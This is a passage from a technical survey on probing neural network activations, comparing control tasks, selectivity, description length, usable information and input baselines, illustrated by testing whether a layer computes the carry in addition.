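ways, where $N = 10^6$. That is a tiny fraction of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ ways to label the pairs.

Take any one of these divisions and compare it with the coin tosses. On average it agrees with half of them. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent random values can stray from its expected value, gives the probability that it agrees with more than 52%:

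$$P(\text{accuracy} \ge 0.52) \;\le\; e^{-2N(0.02)^2} = e^{-800}.$$

There are at most about $2^{844} \approx e^{585}$ divisions, so the probability that any of them reaches 52% is at most about $e^{585-800} = e^{-215}$. In practice, no linear probe gets more than 52% of the random labels right, even on pairs from its own training data. The probe gets 100% of the real carries right, so its selectivity is at least 48 points.

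The table includes two choices between these extremes. Their control accuracies are averages for a linear probe fitted by least squares to all one million pairs.

| What receives a random label | Number of labels drawn | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each value of one digit | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| Each pair of hundreds digits | 100 | about 68% | about 32 |
| Each value of the first number | 1,000 | about 57% | about 43 |
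| Each pair of numbers | 1,000,000 | at most 52% | at least 48 |

Every row uses the same layer, variable and form of probe. Selectivity ranges from 0 to 48 points only because we changed what receives the random labels.

Suppose the network had computed the carry and added it to the layer as a sixty-first number. The probe would still get 100% of the carries right and fit random labels for single digits perfectly. When the random labels are assigned to pairs of numbers, the extra free weight raises the bound slightly, but control accuracy stays below 52%. Selectivity is therefore practically the same whether the network computed the carry or the probe did. This contradicts a common reading of the measure. Barez and colleagues, for example, write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

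An MLP probe with 100 hidden units and one output score gives a similar result. It has 6,201 weights for this task, including constants. If each weight takes 32 bits, the probe can produce at most $2^{198{,}432}$ different labellings, and by the same calculation its control accuracy is at most about 76%. If it learns the carry rule perfectly, its selectivity is therefore at least 23 points.

In a real experiment, selectivity can be high simply because few test inputs appear in the training data. If a researcher uses 5,000 random additions, 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, only about 0.4% of the test pairs will also be in the training data. If every pair has its own random binary label, the highest possible control accuracy is about 50.2%, even for a probe with unlimited memory, so the control task doesn't measure how much the probe can store.

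*Refit the Probe* (2026) used a control of this kind when it probed networks on tasks involving parity, nested brackets and permutations of three objects. It moved each sequence's labels as a block to another sequence. Control accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the accuracy achievable from position in the sequence alone. On the real labels, the probes reached almost 100% for parity and brackets and at least 93.8% for permutations. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, assigned each multiple-choice question a random letter from A to D as its control label. It took selectivity above 25 points as a sign that its result was not an artefact of the type of probe.

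Labels like these are unrelated to the content of a sequence or question, so no probe of any size can predict them for new examples. Control accuracy near chance helps rule out errors in the experiment, such as overlap between training and test data, but it does not show whether the probe had to compute the real labels itself.

### Memorising and computing

Random labels measure how well a probe can memorise. This is the right thing to measure for parts of speech, because no short rule leads from a word's identity to its tag. A probe given only the word's identity must store a tag for each word, as the control task requires. A probe for the carry can compute it from the digits without storing any answers, using one rule that fits in 55 weights and covers a million cases. Random labels for pairs of numbers are hard for the same probe because they follow no rule.

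*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) also argues that control tasks do not suit every problem. It probed language models for the number of times a character occurs in a word. It left out the control task because memorising a label for each word was not a plausible explanation of success in its set-up, and used a linear probe without a constant term. However, the probe could still compute the count itself. If a layer stores the letter at each place in the word, the number of r's is the sum of ten or so yes-or-no values, one per place, which a linear probe can add as easily as it can add digits.

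A control task can still be useful for an algorithmic variable when there are few possible inputs. An MLP probe with 100 hidden units can memorize any labels for the 100 pairs of hundreds digits, so its selectivity in the second row of the table would be 0. A selectivity of 0 means the probe may have memorized the carry for each pair, and holding out some pairs, as described above, can show whether it did.

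### Control accuracy depends on the network too

Control tasks rest on the assumption that control accuracy measures only the probe, since the network was not trained on the random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption by running three methods on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Two were a linear probe and an MLP probe. The third uses no separate probe, but places 200 trained vectors in front of the text and has the model itself output the label.

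| Method | Part of speech, GPT-2 | Control, GPT-2 | Control, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 7.66% |
| MLP probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 35.76% |

Control accuracy depends on more than the method. Between the last two columns it fell for all three methods, and for prompting it fell almost to 6.58%, the accuracy from always giving the most common label. The trained network evidently makes words easier to tell apart, which helps with any task that depends on recognising them, including a random one.

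The two checks also ranked the methods differently. Prompting had the lowest selectivity on GPT-2, at 19.8 points, which suggests that it does the most learning of its own. But the results on the network with random weights suggest that it does the least, since it scored only 13.14% on real parts of speech there, against 47.89% for the MLP probe.

Layers that process numbers can have the same effect. In a layer that stores two digits separately, a linear probe fits about 68% of random labels for digit pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, Shalev Merin found a position where linear probes predicted random functions of two digits almost perfectly, because the network had mixed the digits. Selectivity for the carry would be about 32 points in the first case and close to 0 in the second. This difference comes from the network, but the low value could easily be mistaken for a sign that the probe is too powerful.

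### Control functions

Instead of changing the labels, one can change the activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed control functions, which remove part of the information from an activation vector. If $R$ is the vector, $T$ the label and $c$ the control function, the gain is

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. Their control functions replace the vector for a word in its sentence with a vector for the word alone. The gain then measures how much the sentence adds. They estimated it for parts of speech in eleven languages, using a multilingual version of the language model BERT. BERT had a positive gain over ready-made word vectors in only five. In some languages the estimate was negative, which is impossible for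 the true gain. This happened because training on limited data gave imperfect probes.

The gain for the carry depends on what the control function keeps. If it keeps both numbers, the gain is zero in every layer, because the numbers determine the carry. If it keeps only the first number, about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the carry remain on average. Any layer that contains both numbers then has a gain of about 0.72 bits, whether or not the network has added them.

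Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that control tasks and control functions are equivalent. They start from the probe's cross-entropy loss, which one can write as

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

$H(T)$ is the entropy of the labels, and the last term measures how far the probe's predictions $q$ are from the true probabilities $p$. The loss can be low because the activations contain a lot of information about the label, or because the probe has learned to use that information well. Zhu and Rudzicz then subtract the loss on the real task from the loss on the control task. If the random labels are independent of the activations, the difference equals $I(T;R)$ up to a constant and an error that depends on how well the probe fits each task. The error of the control-function method has nearly the same form.

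Hewitt and Liang's random labels are not independent of the activations, however. The word determines the label, and the activations contain the word, which is why their probes could learn 71% to 93% of the labels. Suppose the activations determine the input completely. Then $H(T) - I(T;R)$ is zero for the carry, and the corresponding difference is zero for the random labels $C$. What remains is

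$$\text{loss}_C - \text{loss}_T = \mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_T.$$

Selectivity in this form only measures how much better the probe fits the carry than it fits a random table. The carry follows a simple rule, which is easier to fit than a random table, so the difference is large even if the layer encodes only the digits.

The experimental evidence that selectivity and gain are equivalent is also fairly weak. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on English, French and Spanish text, using more than 10,000 settings, and calculated the rank correlation between the two criteria, where 1 means that both rank the settings in the same order. The correlations were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14. They considered this strong agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one method gave similar values, from 0.06 to 0.18. Belinkov's survey also calls the two methods almost equivalent in practice.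 But with correlations this low, a probe's rank on one criterion is a poor guide to its rank on the other.

### Random labels for a specific shortcut

Random labels are more informative when they target a particular shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used them this way with language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They took an activation vector from the written reasoning and inserted it into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. A linear probe then predicted from the vector whether the model would answer correctly.

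Vectors from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting a vector's position in the text. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to test for this. The first assigns a single random label to all vectors at the same position. The second shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but makes everything else about a vector uninformative.

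Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a successful vector above an unsuccessful one, where chance is 0.5. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average score over 25 tasks was 0.836 for the real labels, 0.615 for random labels by position and 0.552 for shuffled labels. The corresponding results for Qwen 2.5 7B were 0.796, 0.599 and 0.532. Position alone therefore explains only a small part of the probes' success. The shuffled labels are an especially useful control because they preserve exactly the pattern that the suspected shortcut would rely on.

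A probe that predicts the carry may be adding the digits itself. Shuffling the labels cannot test this, because it destroys the relation between digits and carries that the probe would use. A suitable control would generate the labels with a different rule of similar difficulty that the network had no reason to compute.

### Smaller probes and fewer examples

Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to find better settings for their probes. Besides smaller hidden layers, they tried training on about 10% and 1% of the sentences, stopping training early, and weight decay, which penalises large weights. Smaller training sets raised selectivity for parts of speech, but greatly reduced accuracy on linking words. Weight decay worked only at certain strengths, which they had to find by trial and error. The simplest probes were the most selective overall. These were linear probes for parts of speech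 and their counterpart for pairs of words.

None of these limits prevents a probe from computing a carry. The 10 hidden units that worked well for ELMo are more than enough to compute even the units digit of a sum. A limit tight enough to prevent the addition would also prevent most probes from reading variables that the network stores in a slightly complicated form.

Hewitt and Liang restricted the training data because a probe should need fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise. But the carry is a general rule, and for single digits a linear probe can learn it from 19 well-chosen pairs. A small training set therefore stops a probe from storing a table but not from doing the addition.

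Weight decay does not solve the problem either. Shrinking a linear probe's weights and constant by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged. If the penalty mainly suppresses the small weights for the tens and units, the probe is still about 95% accurate using the hundreds digits alone.

### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.014 bits for 0.99. The total must also include the probe, because Bob does not have its weights.

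Their online code includes this cost without sending any weights. Alice sends a first block of labels with no help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, with the same random seed, and use its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue in this way. For $n$ examples with $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the online codelength is

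$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples, $x$ are the activations and $y$ the labels. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, and most later steps doubled the amount sent. The code is short if the probe predicts well after seeing few examples. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a version that updates the probe after every label.

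Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's embedding layer, its accuracy was 93.7% for real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% for random tags, so selectivity was negative. The codelengths were 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. The probe eventually learned the random tags better, but needed many more examples to do so. Across ten probe settings on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten.

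Their second method sends the probe's weights explicitly and removes hidden units that take more bits to send than they save. On the same layer, it kept 33 and 49 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, against 214 and 137 for the random ones. Both methods thus distinguish a regular pattern from a random table more reliably than accuracy does.

However, the carry is very regular, so its code is short even if the layer contains only digits. Alice and Bob could agree in advance on a list of all the ways a linear probe can divide the million pairs. The list has at most about $2^{844}$ entries, so Alice can identify the right one with about 845 bits, instead of the million bits needed to send the carries one by one. Random labels for the same pairs would still take about a million bits, because almost no random labelings are on the list.

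If the network has added the carry to the layer as a sixty-first number, Alice needs only 6 bits to say which number it is, compared with 845 bits for computing the carry. But both are tiny compared with a million bits, so comparing the code with the one for random labels would suggest a strong regularity in either case. The useful comparison is with the codelength from the raw digits. If the layer gives about the same codelength as the digits, there is no sign that the network has computed the carry. If the layer's codelength is much shorter, the network has done at least part of the computation.

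These figures come from an unusually tidy layer. In a real network, the carry lies along one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the probe must find that direction from examples. The digits may also be harder to read than in one-hot code. Both increase the codelength, so the comparison is only fair if the raw digits come in a form about as easy for the probe to use.

### The case for the strongest probe

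Pimentel and colleagues reject limiting the probe. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate how much information the activations contain about a property. For any probe, the entropy of the labels minus the probe's expected loss is at most this amount. The probe with the lowest loss therefore gives the closest estimate, so they favor using the best probe available, however complex. For each of their estimates, they trained 50 MLP probes and chose the best one on validation data. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the property.

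They also object to control tasks themselves. Many words, such as "love", can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task each word has only one tag. The ideal solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table with no trained weights. A researcher who maximises selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is an important part of knowing a language.

The two sides interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP probe often labelled singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plurals. They suspected that the probe was combining separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" to draw a distinction that ELMo did not make. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP probe made fewer mistakes overall, so the remedy is a better probe. Zhu and Rudzicz side with Hewitt and Liang on the underlying question,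 since a low loss can come from either the activations or the probe.

Every layer that retains the input contains all the information about the carry, so the strongest probe would find the carry in each of these layers. Pimentel and colleagues recognise the general problem and conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. They recommend that future work measure how easily a probe can extract a property, but do not define ease of extraction.

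Strong probes are better suited to showing that a layer lacks something. If a linear probe cannot predict the units digit of a sum, the layer may still contain both of the digits being added, since a linear probe trained in the ordinary way on separate one-hot codes for the two digits is only 10% accurate. If an MLP probe with hundreds of hidden units and plenty of training data also fails, the layer probably does not contain the digits in any readily usable form.

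## Baselines that see only the input

To find out how much of a probe's success comes from the input, we can train the same kind of probe on the input. If this baseline predicts the carry as well as the probe on the layer, the layer's score is no evidence that the network has added anything. If the probe on the layer does better, the network has made the carry easier to predict, but it may have either computed the carry or only put the digits into a form the probe can use more easily.

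### Why the amount of information cannot decide

It might seem simpler to ask whether the layer contains more information about the variable than the input does. By the data processing inequality, it never does. Pimentel and colleagues worked out what this means for BERT. They assume that no two sentences produce the same vectors, so that one could in principle recover the sentence $S$ from BERT's output. For any grammatical label $T$,

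$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S).$$

The first and last quantities are the same, so all the quantities are equal. BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself does, and no experiment could show otherwise. The same argument applies to every layer that retains the digits of an addition problem, including the layers of a network with random weights.

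*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) concludes that probing should not try to estimate mutual information at all. If every sentence is given its own arbitrary integer, that integer has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do. Likewise, an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable original. Mutual information does not account for the computation needed to extract the property from the representation, which is what a researcher wants to know about.

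### Usable information

Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the work into account, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). It depends on a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes. The uncertainty about a label $Y$ after seeing $R$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the set can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\big],$$

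where $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that $f$ gives to the correct label. The usable information is the amount by which seeing $R$ lowers this loss,

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|R),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest loss without any input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

Let $R$ be two digits in one-hot code and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of linear probes. Without input, the lowest loss for the carry is its entropy, 0.993 bits. With the digits, a linear probe can predict the carry correctly for every pair, and scaling up its weights brings the loss as close to zero as we like. All 0.993 bits are therefore usable. For the units digit of the sum, the lowest loss without input is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. As shown above, no linear probe on separate one-hot digits can do better than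 giving every label a probability of 10%, so the lowest loss with the digits is also 3.32 bits. The usable information for a linear probe is therefore zero, even though the two digits determine the answer.

If a network computes the units digit and stores it along a separate direction, the usable information for a linear probe rises from 0 to 3.32 bits. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not violate the data processing inequality because processing can make existing information more usable without creating new information. An MLP probe with three hidden units can use all 3.32 bits whether or not the network computes the digit, because the probe can compute it itself.

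*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that usable information also depends on the direction of prediction. A linear probe that sees a pair of digits gets no usable information about the units digit of their sum. In the opposite direction, a linear probe that sees the units digit in one-hot code can narrow the 100 possible pairs to ten, a gain of 3.32 bits.

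The result therefore depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$. Hewitt and colleagues treat this choice as a hypothesis about how the network stores the variable. A baseline measures how much of the variable the same $\mathcal{V}$ could already extract from the input.

### One-hot input tokens

The simplest baseline gives the probe a one-hot code for the token at each position, which contains nothing the network has learned. If the probe predicts the variable better from the layer's activations than from these codes, the layer encodes the variable in a form that this kind of probe can use more easily.

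The gap can be large simply because the baseline probe has to learn about every token from scratch. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with one-hot codes for words and with fastText word vectors, which are learned from large amounts of text. Both baselines identify the word and nothing else, so in theory they contain the same information about its part of speech. The table gives the estimated uncertainty about part of speech, in bits, that remained after probing for four of their eleven languages.

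| Language | Training words | BERT | fastText | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 |

BERT beat the one-hot baseline in all eleven languages, by 0.22 to 0.99 bits. The largest gain was in Tamil, where BERT did worse than fastText. Tamil had few training words, so the probe had little chance to learn each word's tag from a one-hot code. FastText gives similar vectors to words with similar uses, so a probe can predict the tag of a word that was rare in its training data.

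Numbers can cause the same problem. Llama 3 has one token for each number from 0 to 999, so a one-hot code needs 1,000 places per operand. In 4,000 random training additions, each value occurs about four times as the first number, and about 2% of the values never occur there. The probe must estimate a separate weight for each value, such as 375, from those few examples. If a layer stores the number as digits, the probe can use the same weight for the final 5 in every number ending in 5. The probe on that layer then beats the baseline even if the network has only split the number into digits. To test for addition, the baseline should receive one-hot digits instead of one-hot tokens.

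### The embedding layer

Another common baseline is the embedding layer. Here a gap shows that the later layers have made the variable easier to predict.

Training shapes the embeddings too, so this baseline can hide something the network has learned. Fu and colleagues found that linear probes read the units digit of a number almost perfectly from its embedding. Probing a later layer for that digit will therefore show almost no gap over the baseline, even though the network had to learn to encode it. The small gap only reflects that the digit is already stored in the embedding. A carry depends on two numbers, so no single number's embedding can contain it.

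The embedding baseline fails more seriously when it uses only the token at the probed position. Suppose we probe the last position of "47 + 38 =". The token there is "=", whose embedding is the same in every problem, so the baseline can only predict "no carry" every time and is right 55% of the time. If attention then copies the digits to this position and the network does nothing else, a linear probe on that layer gets every carry right. It beats the baseline by 45 points even though the network hasn't added anything.

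Moving the probe back one token, to the 8 in 38, helps only a little. If the second number ends in $b$, the chance of a carry is $b/10$. The best guess from $b$ alone is therefore right with probability $\max(b/10, 1 - b/10)$, which averages 75% over the ten digits. Copying the other units digit to that position still produces a gap of 25 points. The gap disappears when the baseline receives the concatenated embeddings of both units digits, if the probe can read the digits' values from them.

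Kunz and Kuhlmann raised this problem for language in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (2020). They trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from its vector in models such as BERT and ELMo, and found that the vectors contain a significant amount of information about the exact words nearby. They hypothesized that a probe could learn standard grammatical tasks from these neighbours, even if the vector contained no grammatical structure. A baseline that sees only the word itself would not reveal this.

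In a task where the probe labels the grammatical relation between two words, Pimentel and colleagues found that BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages, by 0.05 to 0.55 bits. But their analysis shows that for perfect probes the gain equals $I(T;S \mid W)$, the information that the sentence $S$ adds about the label $T$ once the word $W$ is known. This quantity is a property of the language. Under the hypothesis, BERT could produce such a gain by copying the neighbouring words into each vector and leaving the probe to compute the relation.

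In a transformer that reads from left to right, any token up to the probed position can contribute to the activations there, so the baseline should receive all of these tokens as separate inputs. Averaging their embeddings loses their order, which a carry can depend on. For example, 14 + 38 has a carry from the units and 41 + 38 does not, although both contain the same digits.

Keeping tokens separate is easy when all prompts have the same format. For text of varying length, one alternative is to train a dedicated model to predict the variable directly from the text. Belinkov lists such models among the "skylines", or upper bounds, that researchers use for comparison. If a small dedicated model learns the rule from the probing data, a probe on activations that retain the text may learn it too.

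### An untrained network

The untrained-network baseline trains the same probe on the activations of a network that has the same architecture as the real one but random weights. Such a network automatically gathers tokens from earlier positions. Belinkov lists Zhang and Bowman (2018) and Conneau et al. (2018) among the baseline's advocates, and notes that in studies of this kind even random features contained significant information that a probe could decode.

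*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used this baseline to study when language models acquire information during training. The study used Pythia, a family of models with released checkpoints from throughout training, starting at step 0. Linear probes on the final hidden state chose between two labels. The table gives results for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where chance is 0.50. The last column shows how often the fully trained model itself preferred the correct answer to the wrong one.

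| Task | Probe at step 0 | Probe after training | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two numbers is greater | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Which of two numbers is smaller | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Whether a comparison is true | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Which of two people receives an object | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whether the subject is singular or plural | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Probes for which of two numbers is greater scored perfectly on the trained model, but they were also right 86% of the time on an untrained network. He et al. suggest that the probe learned a value for each number from its token. A linear probe can then compare the numbers by subtracting one value from the other, just as it can compute a carry by adding two digits. He et al. conclude that these results do not show that the model encodes the comparison.

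He and colleagues' data split did not prevent this. They kept both orders of a pair, such as 64 and 84, in the same part of the data, so the probe was never tested on a pair it had trained on. But their 2,000 questions used only the numbers from 2 to 99, so each number appears about 20 times in each position, which gives the probe plenty of examples to learn its value. Keeping some numbers out of the training data altogether would be a stricter test.

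They also trained probes on only which tokens occurred in the prompt, or how often. This control ignores order, which makes it much weaker than an untrained network for some tasks. In the task about two people, the prompts come in pairs with the same words in a different order and opposite answers. A probe on word counts must give the same answer to both prompts, so it gets exactly one of them right. The untrained network retained enough of the order for a probe to be right 92% of the time.

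The evidence is better for the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural), as in "The keys to the cabinet". By step 512, the probe in the table was 93% accurate, while the model's answers were still at chance. The probe on prompt tokens also stayed near chance, but this was almost inevitable. He et al. tested the probes on nouns missing from their training data, and a token probe has no trained weight for a new noun. The noun's trained embedding would be a more demanding baseline, because the embeddings of "keys" and "books" may already share a plural feature.

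A third control replaced the hidden states with Gaussian noise. The model's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions and there were only 320 prompts about simple subjects, so a linear probe can fit any labels on its training prompts perfectly. On new prompts, the probes trained on noise stayed near chance. This rules out the size of the vectors as an explanation for the high test scores, but it does not show whether the probe derived the label from the input, because the noise contains no information about the input.

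If a probe does better on a trained network than on an untrained one, training has changed the layer in a way that helps the probe. The change may only be that the layer copies its input better. In the experiments of Li, Cotterell and Sachan described above, a linear probe scored 13 points higher on random word labels with GPT-2 than with the same network with random weights, and an MLP probe scored 24 points higher. GPT-2 could not have computed random labels, so both gaps came entirely from words being easier to recognise after training.

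An untrained network can also be too strong a baseline. Suppose a random hidden layer with several hundred ReLU units receives the two digits being added. The layer almost certainly maps the 100 possible pairs of digits to 100 linearly independent vectors. A linear probe can then fit any labels for the pairs, including the units digit of the sum, as long as all the pairs occur in its training data. A probe on a network that computes the units digit would do no better than this baseline, unless the test used pairs that the probe had not seen.

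### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from the layer's score can hide information that the layer adds. Suppose a layer records a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this layer does worse than a probe on the words alone, even though the layer contains exactly the information that the words don't provide.

Hewitt and colleagues solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. If $B$ is the baseline and $\phi(X)$ the layer's activations, conditional probing measures

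$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}]),$$

where the brackets join two vectors end to end. The block of zeros gives both probes the same form and the same number of weights. With the negative of the loss as the measure of performance, the difference estimates the usable information that the layer adds to the baseline, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi(X) \to Y \mid B)$.

They tried the method with linear probes on two language models, ELMo and RoBERTa. For 17 broad parts of speech, simply subtracting the embedding baseline gave 0.20 bits for ELMo's first layer and 0.16 for its second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between the layers therefore came from information that the word's embedding already supplied. In RoBERTa, too, the information missing from the embedding persisted into deeper layers than simple subtraction had suggested.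 But the baseline in these experiments was the embedding of a single word, so anything that attention brought in from the neighbouring words counted as a contribution of the layer, even if the layer only copied it.

For addition, let $B$ be the one-hot encodings of both digits. A linear probe can compute the carry from $B$ without error, so $\mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$ is 100%. The difference is therefore zero even if the network has computed the carry and stored it in the form easiest for the probe to read. Conditional probing with a linear probe never gives a positive result here, so it avoids false positives but also misses a carry that the network did compute.

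A layer can add more information about the units digit, because a linear probe gets no usable information about that digit from $B$. The table shows how many bits a layer adds, depending on what the layer contains.

| What the layer contains | Gain for the carry | Gain for the units digit |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the two digits | 0 | 0 |
| The sum as a single number | 0 | 0 |
| The carry | 0 | 3.32 |
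| The units digit | 0 | 3.32 |
| A separate entry for each of the 100 pairs | 0 | 3.32 |

Giving the probe the sum $a + b$ adds no usable information, because a linear probe can already compute it as a weighted sum of the one-hot codes. Giving it the carry $c$ makes all 3.32 bits about the units digit usable, because the probe can then compute the digit as $a + b - 10c$. The carry has less than one bit of entropy, but computing it is the one nonlinear step that a linear probe cannot perform.

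A researcher using a linear probe to find out whether a layer contains the carry therefore learns nothing from conditional probing for the carry, but may learn something from conditional probing for the units digit. A gain for the units digit shows that the network has combined the digits nonlinearly, but not that it has computed the carry or the units digit. With an MLP probe, the second column of gains would also be zero throughout, because three hidden units are enough to compute the units digit from $B$.

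### Keeping the comparison fair

A gap between the layer probe's score and the input baseline's score means little if one probe had an advantage. Both probes must be of the same kind, because an MLP probe on the layer could beat a linear probe on the digits by doing the nonlinear step itself. They also need the same training examples and the same amount of tuning. If a researcher tries many settings on the layer and only a few on the baseline, the best score will tend to be higher on the layer even if the layer is no better as an input. The baseline must also include every input position whose information could have reached the probed position.

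The researcher estimates the baseline from data, so its score also has a margin of error. On 1,000 test additions, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. If two such accuracies are independent, their difference has a standard error of about one percentage point.

*Excess Separability* shows that this uncertainty can determine whether a result is significant. It used probes to test whether a language model had seen a benchmark's questions during training, and subtracted the accuracy that surface differences between two sets of questions could explain. For models deliberately trained on the questions, this correction varied more between random splits of the data than the test allowed for. Its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the chance results in the test. Once the analysis included this variation, the p-value of the only significant result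 rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

A study of a robot model illustrates several of these conditions. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, examined a network with 7 billion parameters that receives images and text and outputs movements for a robot arm. They asked whether its activations predict how the scene will change. Their target was the difference between two image embeddings,

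$$\Delta e = e_{t+K} - e_t,$$

where $K$ is 1, 3, 10 or 30 time steps. The data came from 400 episodes with 66,931 steps, divided among four sets of tasks. Because a probe might learn the transition itself, they trained linear and MLP probes on the current embedding $e_t$ as a baseline.

The best probes on the activations reached a test $R^2$ of 0.09 to 0.18 for one step and 0.52 to 0.67 for 30 steps. They beat the best probe on the embedding for every set of tasks and every $K$, and in most cases the confidence intervals did not overlap. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA contains an internal model of its environment. In an early version of the network, the probe on the embedding sometimes did better.

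The baseline is essential here, because part of the change is predictable from the present alone. Take one coordinate of the embedding, with a constant mean and variance, and let $\rho$ be its correlation with its own value $K$ steps later. If the coordinate is now far above its mean, it will probably fall. The best linear prediction of the change from the current value then has

$$R^2 = \frac{1-\rho}{2}.$$

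The $R^2$ given by this formula rises from 0.05 to 0.5 as the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0, so a probe with no information about robots would also do better at longer horizons. Real episodes are not this regular, but the formula shows that an $R^2$ of 0.5 could mean very little. Molinari and colleagues instead explain the rise by saying that noise dominates the change over a single step.

They also compared 123 probes with versions trained on shuffled targets, and all 123 passed. These tests show that the activations are related to the change in the scene. But probes on the current image could also pass them, so only the comparison with the embedding is evidence about what the network adds.

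That comparison favoured the activations in two ways. Their score was the best result over four layers and two kinds of probe, with or without the embedding as an additional input, while the embedding's score was the better of only two probes. Molinari and colleagues also averaged the embeddings over all the patches of an image before training the probes. They averaged the activations too, but only after the network had combined information across patches. The averaged activations can therefore retain information about how the patches relate to each other that averaging the embeddings can lose. A baseline that kept the patches separate would show how much of the gap comes from this loss.

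In 12 of the 16 task-horizon combinations, the best probe used both the activations and the embedding. Comparing such a probe with one that uses only the embedding is close to conditional probing, although the two probes differ in size.

### Easier to derive but not computed

Even a fair comparison with the right baseline leaves one kind of false positive. The network may transform the digits so that the variable is easy to derive, without deriving it. The last row of the conditional probing table is an extreme case. A layer with a separate entry for each pair of digits adds 3.32 bits about the units digit, but it contains no sums, so the probe has to learn which ten pairs belong to each label.

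A less artificial case starts from digits on a circle, like those that Levy and Geva found in language models. Let the two digits have the angles $\alpha = 2\pi a/10$ and $\beta = 2\pi b/10$, and suppose that the network multiplies their coordinates and stores the four products

$$\cos\alpha\cos\beta, \quad \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \quad \sin\alpha\cos\beta, \quad \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

A linear probe can finish the addition with two weighted sums:

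$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

These are the coordinates of the units digit of $a + b$ on the same circle. The network has already done the multiplication, which a linear probe cannot do, so the probe only has to pick the nearest of the ten points. The probe beats the one-hot baseline by the full 3.32 bits.

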